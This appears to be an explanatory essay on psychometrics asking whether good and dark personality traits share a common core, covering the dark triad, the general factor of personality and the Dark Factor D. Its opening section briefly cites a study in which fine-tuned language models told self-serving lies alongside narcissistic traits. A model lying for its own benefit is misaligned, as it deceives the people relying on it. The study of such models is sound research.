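# Is there a common core of good and dark personality traits, in people and in language models?

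## What does it mean for traits to share a common core?

Personality psychologists speak of a common core when they suspect that several differently named traits come from one underlying disposition. A trait is a fairly stable tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way, and people differ in how strongly they show it. Researchers have proposed one core behind the traits most people call good, another behind traits such as callousness and deceitfulness, and sometimes a single dimension with the good traits at one end and the bad at the other. In everyday terms, the question is whether a person's honesty is a reason to expect them to be kind, fair and modest too.

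Developers of language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to generate text) face a version of this question. If they train a model to be honest, will it also be kind and fair? They worry, too, that training a model to have one bad trait could give it others. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) compared people with models that had been fine-tuned (trained further on a small, chosen set of examples) and found that self-serving lies went with narcissistic traits in both. How much this similarity matters depends on what a shared core is, which psychologists have debated mostly in relation to people.

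### Correlation, and the maps of personality

Researchers usually measure a trait by asking people to rate statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and averaging the answers. To see whether two traits are related, they compute a correlation, *r*, which runs from -1 to 1. If *r* is 1, one score predicts the other exactly. If *r* is 0, knowing one score doesn't help predict the other with a straight line. If *r* is negative, people who score high on one trait tend to score low on the other. Squaring *r* gives the shared variance, the fraction of the variation in one trait that the other predicts.

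Two traits that correlate at .30, a respectable figure in this field, share 9% of their variance. If scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of people who are above average on one trait are also above average on the other, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This tendency is real, but it is a poor basis for judging any one person.

The .30 figure comes from research on HEXACO, one of two personality models that matter here. The older model, the Big Five, has five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and other unpleasant emotions). HEXACO, which dates from the early 2000s, adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty. It also redefines agreeableness and replaces neuroticism with a somewhat different trait called emotionality. *Psychometric Properties of the HEXACO-100*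 (Lee and Ashton, 2016) defines honesty-humility as a tendency to treat others fairly even when one could exploit them, and agreeableness as a tendency to be patient with others even when they treat one unfairly.

Sincerity, fairness and modesty go together well enough that Lee and Ashton count them as parts of one trait, honesty-humility, which answers part of the opening question. Kindness is harder to place. When they analysed 25 narrow scales together, the altruism scale, their closest measure of kindness, was moderately related to honesty-humility, agreeableness and emotionality.

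Honesty-humility and agreeableness correlated at .30 when 2,868 students described themselves, and at .39 when close acquaintances described them. Among 100,318 people who answered the same 100 questions online, the correlation was .42. But Lee and Ashton noticed that many of these people had come from newspaper articles with headlines such as "How Machiavellian Are You?", and that these newcomers scored lower on both traits and varied more in honesty-humility. Among the 8,233 people who had answered before this influx, the correlation was .28. Estimates of how strongly good traits correlate therefore depend on who is sampled.

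### One factor from three correlations

The dark traits are a good example because there are so few of them. In *The Dark Triad of personality*, Paulhus and Williams (2002) named three traits the "dark triad" and measured them in students rather than in patients or prisoners. Machiavellianism is a tendency to manipulate people. Narcissism covers grandiosity, entitlement and a sense of superiority. Psychopathy combines impulsiveness and thrill-seeking with low empathy and little anxiety. *Validation of Two Short Personality Inventories Using Self-Descriptions in Natural Language* quotes typical statements from a later 27-item questionnaire, the Short Dark Triad: "Most people can be manipulated", "People see me as a natural leader" and "Payback needs to be quick and nasty".

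In Paulhus and Williams's sample of 245 students, all three correlations were positive, between .25 and .50. Psychologists call it a positive manifold when nearly all the measures in a set correlate positively with each other. This pattern suggests that a single unobserved variable may underlie all the measures. Researchers infer such a variable, called a factor, from the correlations. A loading is a number, usually between -1 and 1, that measures how strongly a trait or questionnaire item is related to the factor.

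The simplest model treats each trait score as

score = loading × factor + remainder,

with all scores on a common scale (average 0, variance 1) and with remainders that have nothing to do with the factor or with one another. Two traits can then correlate only through the factor, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

Muris, Merckelbach, Otgaar and colleagues (2017), in *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature*, pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found the three traits substantially intercorrelated. To see what a single factor makes of such a pattern, take three correlations chosen for illustration: .34 between Machiavellianism and narcissism, .58 between Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and .34 between narcissism and psychopathy. Write the unknown loadings as M, N and P. Then

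M × N = .34, M × P = .58, N × P = .34.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives M² = (.34 × .58) / .34 = .58, so M is about .76. The same method gives the other two values.

| Trait | Loading on the factor | Variance the factor explains | Variance left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | .76 | 58% | 42% |
| Narcissism | .45 | 20% | 80% |
| Psychopathy | .76 | 58% | 42% |

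A trait's squared loading is the share of its variance that the factor explains. This is easy to confuse with the variance that two traits share with each other, which is their squared correlation. For Machiavellianism and psychopathy, that is only .58², or 34%. It is lower because each trait reflects the factor imperfectly, and predicting one trait from the other combines both sources of error.

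On these numbers, the "core" of the dark triad is mostly what Machiavellianism and psychopathy have in common, and four fifths of narcissism lies outside it. Real samples can give quite different loadings. *Self-Reports of Past Malevolent Behavior and Narcissism as Predictors of Malevolent Creativity* used a twelve-item questionnaire and found correlations of .37, .55 and .23, in the same order. The same arithmetic gives loadings of .94, .39 and .58, which make the core nearly identical to Machiavellianism.

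Neither calculation tests whether a single factor exists, because a one-factor model of three measures has three unknown loadings and only three correlations from which to estimate them. The model therefore reproduces the correlations perfectly whether or not it is true. The calculation can fail only by producing an impossible loading. *Dark Triad and Interpersonal Forgiveness* found a correlation of only .05 between narcissism and psychopathy. If that replaced the .34 above and the other two figures stayed the same, Machiavellianism would need a loading of about 2, which is impossible. But plausible loadings are not evidence for the model. A proper test needs at least four measures, which give six correlations for four loadings. A single factor then requires that *r*₁₂ × *r*₃₄ = *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄ = *r*₁₄ × *r*₂₃, which real data can contradict.

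The example may also contain fewer than three traits. Persson (2019), in *The Latent Structure of the Dark Triad*, argues that researchers have been measuring one trait under two names, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, an error known as the jangle fallacy. In theory, a Machiavellian is a patient planner. Experts who drew up ideal profiles gave Machiavellianism 3.78 out of 5 for deliberation and psychopathy 1.60. Yet people who score high on Machiavellianism questionnaires tend to be impulsive. Persson also cites a meta-analysis by Vize and colleagues that compared how the dark traits relate to other variables. The profiles of Machiavellianism and psychopathy agreed at .86, compared with .57 and .60 for the pairs that include narcissism. Miller, Vize, Crowe and colleagues (2019), in *A Critical Appraisal of the Dark-Triad Literature and Suggestions for Moving Forward*, likewise list the poor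 separation of the two measures among the field's neglected problems.

Paulhus and Williams rejected the idea that the three traits are equivalent, partly because they related differently to other measures (psychopathy, for example, stood out for low neuroticism). Persson replies that Machiavellianism statements are worded more mildly, so more people agree with them, and that this alone could make the correlations differ even if Machiavellianism and psychopathy are a single dimension. If that is right, much of the correlation between the two is one trait correlating with itself, and a factor that explains it does little to show that distinct traits share a core.

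### Higher-order and bifactor models

Researchers with many questionnaire items, rather than three finished scores, have two common ways to build in a general factor.

```
Higher-order model
  general factor → Machiavellianism → Machiavellianism items
  general factor → narcissism       → narcissism items
  general factor → psychopathy      → psychopathy items

Bifactor model
  general factor    → all the items, directly
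  narrower factor 1 → Machiavellianism items only
  narrower factor 2 → narcissism items only
  narrower factor 3 → psychopathy items only
```

In a higher-order model, the general factor is linked to items only through the traits. Suppose narcissism loads .45 on the general factor, and two narcissism items load .70 and .50 on narcissism. The items' loadings on the general factor must then be .70 × .45 = .32 and .50 × .45 = .23. If one item loads twice as strongly as another on narcissism, it must also load twice as strongly on the general factor. With only three traits, the part of the model that links them to the general factor is identical to the earlier worked example, so it can't be tested either.

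A bifactor model drops that restriction. Each item loads directly on the general factor and on one narrower factor, and the factors are independent. The item about being a natural leader could then load very weakly on the general factor while an item about deserving special treatment loads strongly. This is often more realistic. But the higher-order model is a special case of the bifactor model, so the bifactor model can hardly fit worse, and its extra parameters can also fit quirks in how people answer. A better fit is therefore weak evidence that a general factor exists.

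The narrower factors in a bifactor model may also not match their names. The "narcissism" factor is whatever narcissism items still share once the general factor is removed, and that may no longer look much like narcissism. Persson tabulates figures from Muris and colleagues that give an idea of the change, though they come from a simpler method of removing the overlap, which is to control statistically for the other two dark traits. With that control, narcissism's correlation with agreeableness goes from -.21 to -.03, with conscientiousness from -.01 to .16, and with extraversion from .31 to .37. What remains is associated with being outgoing and slightly more conscientious, and is almost unrelated to agreeableness, so it would be odd to call it a dark trait.

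Neither model can produce a large general factor when the correlations between traits are small. Lee and Ashton make this point about personality as a whole. About half of the ten correlations among Big Five scales are typically between .20 and .40 or higher, but in their students' self-reports only one of the fifteen correlations among HEXACO scales exceeded .20. With correlations this small, any factor above the six HEXACO traits is likely to be small too.

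### Why a factor is not yet a cause

A general factor summarises correlations, but it may not correspond to anything in a person. Intelligence researchers have argued about whether it does for more than a century.

Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and explained each score as the sum of a general factor and something specific to the test. The analogous claim for dark traits is that one disposition contributes to them all. One proposal is the dark factor, or D, a general tendency to pursue one's own advantage at others' expense. But as early as 1914, Godfrey Thomson saw that the test data could be explained without a general factor (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009, *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*). He supposed that the mind contains many small elements, or "bonds", and that each test draws on some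 of them. On his account, two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same bonds.

The same idea can reproduce the dark triad correlations in the worked example without any general dark disposition. Suppose conduct depends on 1,000 small, unrelated influences, such as a taste for risk, a quick temper or a childhood in which flattery was rewarded. Let Machiavellianism and psychopathy each be the sum of 580 of these influences, picked at random, and let narcissism be the sum of 200, also picked at random. Machiavellianism and psychopathy will share about 336 influences, which gives a correlation of 336/580, or .58. Narcissism will share about 116 with each of the others, which gives a correlation of 116/√(580 × 200), or .34. In general, two traits that draw on fractions *p* and *q* of the influences correlate at about √(*pq*), so the fraction a trait draws on takes the place of its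 squared loading in the one-factor model.

Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, conclude that Spearman's and Thomson's models are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sees little harm to Spearman in this, pointing out that Thomson disowned any claim to describe the mind's physical workings and arguing that his bonds model amounts to Spearman's ideas reached from another starting point. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, an online notebook page, tentatively suggests that there may be a way to tell the models apart. A model with fewer factors than tests confines people's expected scores to a flat surface within the space of possible scores, while a Thomson model with more abilities than tests does not, though noise in the scores would make this difference harder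 to detect.

Traits might also strengthen one another. Bartholomew and colleagues mention a third model of intelligence, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. In this model, separate abilities help each other grow, and positive correlations build up during development. Similarly, a habitual liar could lose friends, and with them chances to practise kindness, until dishonesty and coldness go together in people who began with only one of the two. In such a model, a "core" can be one trait that connects the others in a network, with no hidden variable behind it. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* uses the word this way when it names affective dissonance (roughly, feeling good at another's distress) as the core connecting the three traits of the dark triad.

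Some of the correlation may also come from how people rate others or themselves. Evaluative bias, the tendency to rate a person as good or bad overall regardless of the item, makes scores on all favourable traits rise or fall together. Lee and Ashton suspect a form of this bias in their own data, where honesty and patience correlate more strongly in acquaintances' reports than in self-reports. They suggest that an acquaintance who has just quarrelled with someone may mark that person down on both traits, though they could not test this directly.

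All four mechanisms can produce the same table of correlations, but they differ in what happens to other traits when one changes. If a single disposition underlies honesty and kindness, improving it improves both. On Thomson's account, the effect depends on which small influences changed, and a person could become much more honest through influences that don't affect kindness. If traits reinforce each other, a change in one would spread to the others, though perhaps only after years. If the correlation came only from how raters judge people, a person could become more honest without becoming kinder, even if their ratings for both go up. A developer who trains a model for honesty and hopes it will also become kinder is relying on one of the first three mechanisms, but a positive manifold is not enough to tell which of them, if any, is at work.

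## Is there one general factor of personality?

The most ambitious version of the common-core idea puts a single factor above all the broad traits. People high on this general factor of personality, or GFP, would tend to be friendly, hard-working, outgoing, curious and emotionally stable. Psychologists mostly accept that questionnaire scores show this pattern, but they disagree about whether people's actual personalities do.

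### From five traits to one

Researchers first extracted the Big Five with a method that forces the five factors to be uncorrelated, but the questionnaire scales they then built did correlate. In 1997 John Digman analyzed these correlations in 14 data sets and found two higher-order factors. One combined agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism), and the other combined extraversion and openness. As Simsek, Koydemir and Schutz (2012) recount, Colin DeYoung and colleagues later found two similar factors and named them stability and plasticity. But Digman's analysis has not held up well. *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality* repeated it on the same 14 correlation tables with more suitable methods, and got impossible estimates, poor fit or both for almost all of them.

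In 2007, Janek Musek used different questionnaires in three samples and found a factor one level higher, which Musek (2024) calls a very strong first factor, the "Big One". A high score on it reflects the desirable end of all five traits. J. Philippe Rushton and various co-authors then reported a general factor of personality (GFP) in many questionnaires. *The General Factor of Personality* (van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker, 2010) pooled 212 samples with 144,117 people in a meta-analysis and found evidence of stability, plasticity and a GFP above them.

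The correlations behind the general factor are modest. They averaged .23 in that meta-analysis, according to *Comparing Job Applicants to Non-applicants Using an Item-level Bifactor Model* (Anglim, Morse and colleagues, 2017). Ulrich Schimmack, a critic of the GFP, analysed two large online data sets on his blog, Replication Index (2019). The correlations ranged from .11 to .27 in one and from .07 to .28 in the other, all in the desirable direction.

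A correlation of .23 means that two traits share about 5% of their variance. Yet Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021), in *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?*, put the share of variance that the GFP explains at 20 to 60%. The figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. If all ten correlations among the five traits were exactly .23, a one-factor model would give each trait a loading of .48, and the factor would explain 23% of each trait's variance. Many studies instead use the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. With the same correlations, it captures (1 + 4 × .23) / 5, or 38%. It would capture 20% even if the five traits were unrelated, because any one scale accounts for a fifth of the total variance.

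Revelle and Wilt (2010), in *A methodological critique of claims for a general factor of personality*, show that using the size of the first component to infer a general factor can be badly misleading. They construct several sets of six items, all with an average correlation of .30 and a first component of the same size. In one set, every item correlates .30 with every other, and there is a general factor. In another, the items form two groups of three that correlate .75 within each group and zero between groups, so there is no general factor.

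They prefer omega hierarchical, the share of the variance in people's total scores that comes from the general factor. In these two sets it is .72 and 0. In the data sets that Musek and Rushton used, it averaged .38, compared with .73 for tests of mental ability. Some of the published figures were also easy to misread. Rushton and Paul Irwing reported that the GFP explained 54% of the variance in stability and plasticity, but this was only 16% of the variance in the trait scales. When a GFP sits above just two factors, the only evidence for it is the correlation between them, and a single correlation cannot test a model with two unknown loadings.

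Revelle and Wilt add that a personality scale, unlike an ability test, has no natural direction. They take 24 items that reflect two unrelated traits in varying mixtures, with no general factor, and reverse the scoring of half of them. Omega hierarchical rises from 0 to .72. This is a good reason for caution about questionnaires with many items, but it is a weaker objection to the Big Five result, because reversing one scale, neuroticism, is enough to make all ten correlations positive, and most sets of ten correlations can't be made positive by any choice of reversals. Something does push the scores in the desirable direction. Revelle and Wilt answer the question of whether there is a general factor with "Not one that is worth talking about", which is more a judgement about its size than a proof that it is absent.

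### Social effectiveness

Supporters of the GFP think it reflects social effectiveness, or emotional intelligence, meaning that a person knows how emotions and social situations work and is able and willing to use that knowledge. Van der Linden and colleagues give the example of two people with the same inborn tendency to anxiety. The one with more emotional intelligence manages it better and so scores lower on neuroticism. The same skill would restrain anger, impulsiveness and rigidity, moving several traits in the desirable direction at once. They do not claim that the GFP makes the narrower traits redundant, since a person can be friendly but slightly lazy.

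*Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence* (van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues, 2017) pooled 142 data sources covering 36,268 people. The general factor of personality (GFP) overlaps heavily with emotional intelligence when people rate their own emotional intelligence, but both scores then come from the same sort of self-description. *The Relationship Between Trait Emotional Intelligence and Personality* replicated the strong correlation. It also found a correlation of -.86 between the GFP and neuroticism, so on that evidence the general factor in its sample was little more than low neuroticism.

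Links between GFP scores and outcomes that people do not report about themselves are better evidence. In the 2010 meta-analysis, van der Linden and colleagues found that people with higher GFP scores got better performance ratings from their supervisors. The 2021 review adds links to objectively measured delinquency, leadership and, among Tsimane men in Bolivia, number of children. Self-flattery on a questionnaire would not obviously produce any of these links, but they do not require a common cause either. If conscientiousness and emotional stability each helped at work for separate reasons, a score that added them together would also predict performance.

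The reviewers' most striking figure comes from a 2017 meta-analysis by Pelt and colleagues. Extraversion correlated .15 with job performance, but -.01 after the researchers removed the general factor of personality (GFP). The reviewers take this to mean that the GFP accounts for nearly all of the correlation. It may account for much of it, but a GFP score is partly made up of extraversion, so removing the score also removes some of what extraversion contributes by itself.

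In *No Evidence that Social Desirability Response Set Explains the General Factor*, Rushton and Stephen Erdle tested whether faking explains the GFP. They used a lie scale, a set of questions meant to catch people who claim implausibly good behaviour. In self-ratings from 322 pairs of twins, the lie scale correlated with the traits that make up the GFP, but the GFP remained after they controlled for it. The same happened with four measures of mood and self-esteem in 133 students. This counts against deliberate lying as the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that people sincerely see themselves too favourably, which a lie scale may not detect. Anglim and colleagues point out that lie scales partly measure real differences in conduct, so it is unclear what controlling for them removes.

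### Asking more than one person

Ratings from several people offer a cleaner test. Suppose Anna and a friend both rate Anna's extraversion and agreeableness. The two traits might correlate in Anna's own answers because she has a high opinion of herself, but that opinion can't affect her friend's answers. The test is therefore to correlate one person's rating of extraversion with the other's rating of agreeableness. If the traits really go together, and the two raters are equally good judges whose errors are unrelated, this correlation should be about as large as the one within a single rater's answers, which is about .23. If only the raters' overall opinions link the traits, it should be near zero.

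*Towards understanding assessments of the Big Five* compared self-ratings with ratings by peers and parents. The three kinds of rater agreed about each trait, but different traits did not correlate across raters. DeYoung's 2006 multi-rater study had more mixed results. Stability and plasticity still appeared when he modelled what different raters had in common, so some of the clustering seems real. According to Replication Index, the single factor above stability and plasticity did not appear.

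Ivana Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues turned this into a formal model in 2009. In the model, each rating reflects the trait itself, a broader factor (stability or plasticity), and the rater's evaluative bias, or "halo". Schimmack reports that in several further data sets, too, the general evaluative part of the ratings was specific to the individual rater. He is defending his own model, and he concedes that the stability factor was hard to find in some of the data.

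Van der Linden and colleagues object that these analyses control for agreement on the individual traits and so remove the GFP as well. Researchers who simply compare GFP scores from self-ratings with GFP scores from someone else's ratings find substantial overlap, but some overlap would appear without any general factor. Suppose five traits are unrelated, two raters agree at .50 on each, and each rater's private halo makes that rater's five ratings correlate at .23. The two total scores will still correlate at about .26, because the raters agree on the traits that make up the totals. Anglim and colleagues cite a result from Chen and colleagues (2016) that is harder for critics to dismiss. Chen and colleagues separated the general factor from the five traits and found initial evidence that it still correlated between self-ratings and ratings by others. Either some of the halo is accurate,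 or friends pick up a person's flattering view of themselves.

### Wording and blended items

If the GFP comes from how people react to flattering statements, less flattering statements should shrink it. Martin Bäckström and colleagues tested this in 2009 by rewriting questionnaire items in more neutral terms. The average loading on the general factor fell from .56 to .09. Van der Linden and colleagues reply that the factor never disappears completely, but at a loading of .09 it explains less than 1% of a trait's variance, compared with 31% before. Their stronger reply is that some statements are desirable because they describe good conduct, and a neutral version of "I keep my promises" may no longer measure whether someone keeps promises.

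In the same year, Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that many items and narrow traits are blends of broad traits. "Adventurous", for example, reflects both extraversion and openness. If a researcher counts it only towards extraversion, the extraversion and openness scales will correlate even if the broad traits are independent. Van der Linden and colleagues object that this approach removes the correlations without explaining why they occurred. The objection is partly fair, since someone still has to explain why so many blends combine two desirable traits.

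Richardson, Bates and colleagues (2025), in *Are Higher-Order Constructs in Evolutionary Psychology Attributable to Omitted Cross-Loading Bias?*, tested the idea on 1,791 American adults who had rated themselves on a list of adjectives. Their model let every adjective reflect all five traits. They found 35 secondary loadings above .10. Every correlation between traits was smaller than in a conventional model, and the correlation between neuroticism and agreeableness fell almost to zero. They conclude that the general factor of personality is probably an artefact.

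Their own figures support something narrower. When they added a general factor to the model, all but four of the loadings on it exceeded .30, and omega hierarchical was .79, close to the .80 they treat as adequate. Neuroticism was the main exception, with three of its four items loading below .20. So the general factor in this sample covered nearly everything except neuroticism, whereas in the emotional intelligence study it was nearly the same as low neuroticism. A real disposition at the top of personality should look more alike across questionnaires. Revelle and Wilt found similar inconsistency in five older Big Five data sets. Only some pairs reached the similarity of .95 that they would expect of a single factor, and the lowest was .79.

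### What job applicants do to the scores

Job applicants have a reason to look good, which makes them useful for studying evaluative bias. Anglim and colleagues obtained answers to the 200-item HEXACO questionnaire from an Australian consultancy. The answers came from 1,613 job applicants and 1,613 people of similar age and sex who had answered for confidential research and a chance to win a travel voucher.

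They express the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of scores within the groups. On a scale from 1 to 5, applicants averaged 4.01 for honesty-humility and non-applicants averaged 3.66. The pooled standard deviation was about 0.41, so *d* = (4.01 - 3.66) / 0.41, or roughly 0.86. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the average applicant scores above about 80% of non-applicants. For agreeableness, *d* was 1.06, which puts the average applicant above about 86%.

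People who apply for jobs may be more agreeable than people who don't. To check, the researchers used data from 260 of the applicants and 347 of the non-applicants who had taken a similar questionnaire purely for research, typically a year or more later.

| Trait | *d*, all participants | *d*, follow-up group, first test | *d*, follow-up group, later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
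| Agreeableness | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Extraversion | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Openness | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Emotionality | -0.14 | 0.04 | 0.28 |

Most of the difference disappeared when no job was at stake. (The gap in emotionality probably arose because the follow-up applicants included more women.) Honesty was among the traits that people exaggerated most when they were seeking a job.

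Anglim and colleagues then fitted a bifactor model whose general factor was evaluative. Applicants scored 1.31 standard deviations higher on that factor. In this model, the average difference between the groups on the four traits that had shifted most fell from 0.88 to 0.30, so the evaluative factor explains about two thirds of the applicant effect. In an earlier experiment, 185 students were told to answer as if they badly wanted a job. The items whose answers they changed most were also the ones that loaded most strongly on the evaluative factor (r = .86).

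Among the non-applicants, the same factor accounted for most of what the six traits had in common. Their average correlation, ignoring sign, dropped from .37 to .13. Some drop is inevitable, because a bifactor model assigns shared variance to the general factor whatever the source of that variance. The match with deliberate faking is independent evidence that the factor tracks desirability. But a person who really is honest, patient and diligent would also agree with the desirable items and so score high on the factor. Anglim and colleagues leave open how far the factor reflects bias, and they expect a reasonable part of it to be real among non-applicants.

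Stability over time doesn't settle the question either. Waaktaar, Skaug and Torgersen (2025), in *The etiological relationship between the general factors of psychopathology and personality*, followed 1,538 pairs of Norwegian twins between the ages of 12 and 22. The general personality factor was substantially stable, and genetic differences explained most of that stability. This rules out passing moods or careless answers on one occasion as the explanation. However, the twins described themselves, and a lasting, partly inherited habit of thinking well of oneself would give the same result. The study also extracted a single factor at each age without testing whether one was needed, a practice that Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, criticises across psychology.

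What honesty predicts about a person's other traits depends heavily on how one interprets the evaluative factor. Among Anglim and colleagues' non-applicants, honesty-humility correlated .50 with agreeableness, .51 with conscientiousness and .34 with extraversion in the model without an evaluative factor. In the model with one, the correlations were .17, -.05 and -.34. If the factor is real character, we should expect an honest person to be noticeably more patient, diligent and outgoing than average, but if it is all bias, we should expect them to be slightly more patient, no more diligent and rather less outgoing.

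## What is the dark factor, and how much do dark traits share?

The five broad traits of personality correlate at only about .23 on average, which leaves a lot of room to doubt that anything unites them. Dark traits correlate more strongly with one another. In *The dark core of personality* (2018), Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler argued that all dark traits arise from a single disposition, much as Spearman thought one general factor lay behind every mental test. They named it the Dark Factor of Personality, or D.

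### Gain, harm and excuses

In *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019) describe people high in D as tending to maximize their own utility while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others", and as holding "beliefs that serve as justifications". They define these terms broadly. Utility includes money, status, pleasure and a feeling of superiority. Disutility is any material, emotional or physical cost to someone else. A justifying belief is almost any belief that makes the harm seem acceptable to the person causing it, for example that they deserve more than others, that the world is a competitive jungle, or that stupid people deserve to be exploited. A person can be high in D without holding any particular one of these beliefs.

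Dark traits differ in which part of the dark factor they emphasize. Egoists want some advantage and accept harm to everyone else as a side effect. Sadists enjoy the harm itself. Spiteful people will accept harm to themselves to hurt someone else, and one spitefulness questionnaire includes a statement about being willing to take a punch so that a disliked person gets two. Narcissists mostly gain status and admiration, and they have prominent beliefs about their own superiority, but they can feel superior without harming anyone. Moral disengagement is almost entirely justification. It consists of habits of thought, such as dehumanizing people or shifting blame, that let someone behave unethically without feeling bad.

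Spitefulness is somewhat hard to fit into the definition. Someone who takes a punch to hurt an enemy maximizes utility only if the satisfaction counts as utility and outweighs the pain. But if such satisfactions count, nearly any deliberate act maximizes utility, and this part of the definition rules out very little. D differs from ordinary ambition in how little weight a person gives to harm done to others. The treatment of self-interest, the motivation to pursue things like money, status, achievement and happiness, fits this reading. The 2018 paper included it among the dark traits, but a year later Moshagen and colleagues left it out because pursuing such things rarely implies harm to others.

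Other researchers had already proposed simpler cores. A British Psychological Society digest remarks that D sounds rather like spite plus "callous manipulation", which Jones and Figueredo had proposed in 2013 as the core of the dark triad. Volmer, Koch and Wolff (2019) mention another suspicion, that the dark triad traits share little more than low honesty-humility. Moshagen and colleagues respond to the callous manipulation proposal by arguing that D also covers exploiting people without manipulating them, hurting others even when it harms oneself, and the beliefs that justify such behaviour. They admit that these differences still need testing. Their own data slightly support their view, since D correlated only between -.31 and -.37 with a questionnaire on empathy, and one would expect a stronger correlation if D were mainly callousness.

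### Nine traits and one factor

The team searched recent issues of personality journals for articles about dark traits. The 2018 paper used nine: egoism, Machiavellianism, moral disengagement, narcissism, psychological entitlement (the sense that one deserves more than others), psychopathy, sadism, self-interest and spitefulness. Participants answered 93 statements from questionnaires on all nine. If, for example, every pair of traits correlated at .50, a one-factor model would give each trait a loading of .71, and the factor would explain half of each trait's variance. The same calculation for the Big Five gave 23%.

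The University of Copenhagen, in *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*, told the public that someone with one of these tendencies is likely to have one or more of the others. That is reasonable because there are eight others, but the link between any given pair of traits is weaker than this suggests. If the correlation is .50 and scores follow bell curves, about two thirds of people who are above average on one trait are above average on the other. Of those in the top tenth on one trait, about a third are also in the top tenth on the other, which is three times the share expected by chance but still a minority.

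The researchers compared two models of the answers, one with nine separate factors that could correlate in any pattern and one bifactor model with D as the general factor. They took the results as support for a single general factor, but the bifactor model again has the advantage of more parameters. With 93 statements, its basic form has 186 adjustable loadings, while the other model has 93 loadings and 36 correlations.

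Moshagen and colleagues grant in the 2019 paper that the bifactor model is hard to tell apart from a higher-order model. They say either will do if the goal is only to measure D, since the general factor is often virtually identical in both. This is a good reply to the worry that people's D scores depend on the choice of model, but it doesn't address the worry that a general factor of either kind may only summarize correlations that arose in some other way.

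### How much of a trait is D?

The team's main measure of how far D "absorbs" a trait is the explained common variance, or ECV. Common variance is the part of people's answers that statements share with other statements, through D or through a narrower factor. The ECV is the fraction of it that comes from D. Take two statements from a spitefulness scale and two from a scale of narcissistic self-admiration, with loadings invented for illustration:

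| Statement | Loading on D | Squared | Loading on its own trait's factor | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitefulness 1 | .70 | .49 | .20 | .04 |
| Spitefulness 2 | .60 | .36 | .10 | .01 |
| Self-admiration 1 | .30 | .09 | .60 | .36 |
| Self-admiration 2 | .40 | .16 | .50 | .25 |

For spitefulness, D accounts for .49 + .36 = .85 of a total common variance of .90, so the ECV is .94. For self-admiration, D accounts for .25 of .86, so the ECV is .29. Across all four statements, the ECV is 1.10 / 1.76, or .63.

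The ECV leaves out the variance that a statement doesn't share with the others, including the effects of careless answers and of the statement's particular wording. Each statement has a total variance of 1, so D explains only 1.10 / 4, or 28%, of the variance in these four answers, even though the ECV is .63. When Moshagen and colleagues analysed real answers to 118 statements about 12 dark traits, D explained 78% of the common variance on average, but a first factor extracted from the same statements explained only 30% of the total variance.

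In that analysis the ECV was .92 for psychopathy and .90 for both Machiavellianism and "Frustralia", a trait from Goran Knežević's work that means amorality arising from frustration. Psychopathy's own variance was not statistically distinguishable from zero, even with 77,218 participants. Some forms of narcissism and entitlement have much more variance of their own, according to Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig (2023), in *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core*. This fits the worked example at the start, in which four fifths of narcissism's variance lay outside the core of the dark triad.

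### Must dark traits correlate?

Horsten and colleagues write that dark traits share an element of aversiveness by definition and are therefore related. A sceptic could argue that a general factor of aversiveness is unsurprising if researchers group these traits together because they are all aversive.

I don't think the objection works in that simple form, because two traits can both be harmful and still be unrelated. A greedy person need not enjoy cruelty, and a vengeful person might be generous to everyone who hasn't wronged them. The definitions of greed and vengefulness don't determine how often the two occur together, so the strong correlations are an empirical finding.

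The objection is stronger against the questionnaires. Tiwari, Moshagen and colleagues (2021), in *The Dark Factor of Personality and Risk-Taking*, acknowledge that scales for different dark traits sometimes contain almost identical statements. One exploitativeness scale has "I'm perfectly willing to profit at the expense of others", and a selfishness scale has a statement about taking advantage of people before they take advantage of you. Someone who agrees with one of these is likely to agree with the other, whatever the scales are called. Persson raised the same problem about Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but here it affects more traits.

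Moshagen and colleagues hold that the malevolent parts of any dark trait come from D, and that whatever lies outside D is not malevolent in itself. Psychopathy, for instance, often includes disinhibition, meaning poor planning and weak impulse control. Disinhibition is only loosely related to D, and they explain that acting on impulse doesn't imply ill will. The explanation is sensible, but if researchers can dismiss every feature that doesn't correlate with D as not really dark, no finding could count against the theory.

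Their best answer is a test that the theory could fail. If D leaves out something malevolent, then what remains of a trait after removing D should still help predict harmful conduct. In their studies it rarely did, particularly when they observed behaviour instead of asking about it. But they expect exceptions for narrower outcomes, where a feature such as disinhibition may affect how a person does harm.

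### From 184 statements to 16

The questionnaires behind the 2018 results were not ideal for measuring D. About a quarter of the 93 statements loaded weakly on it, and only 10 were worded so that agreement meant a low score. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which raises all the correlations when so few statements are reversed.

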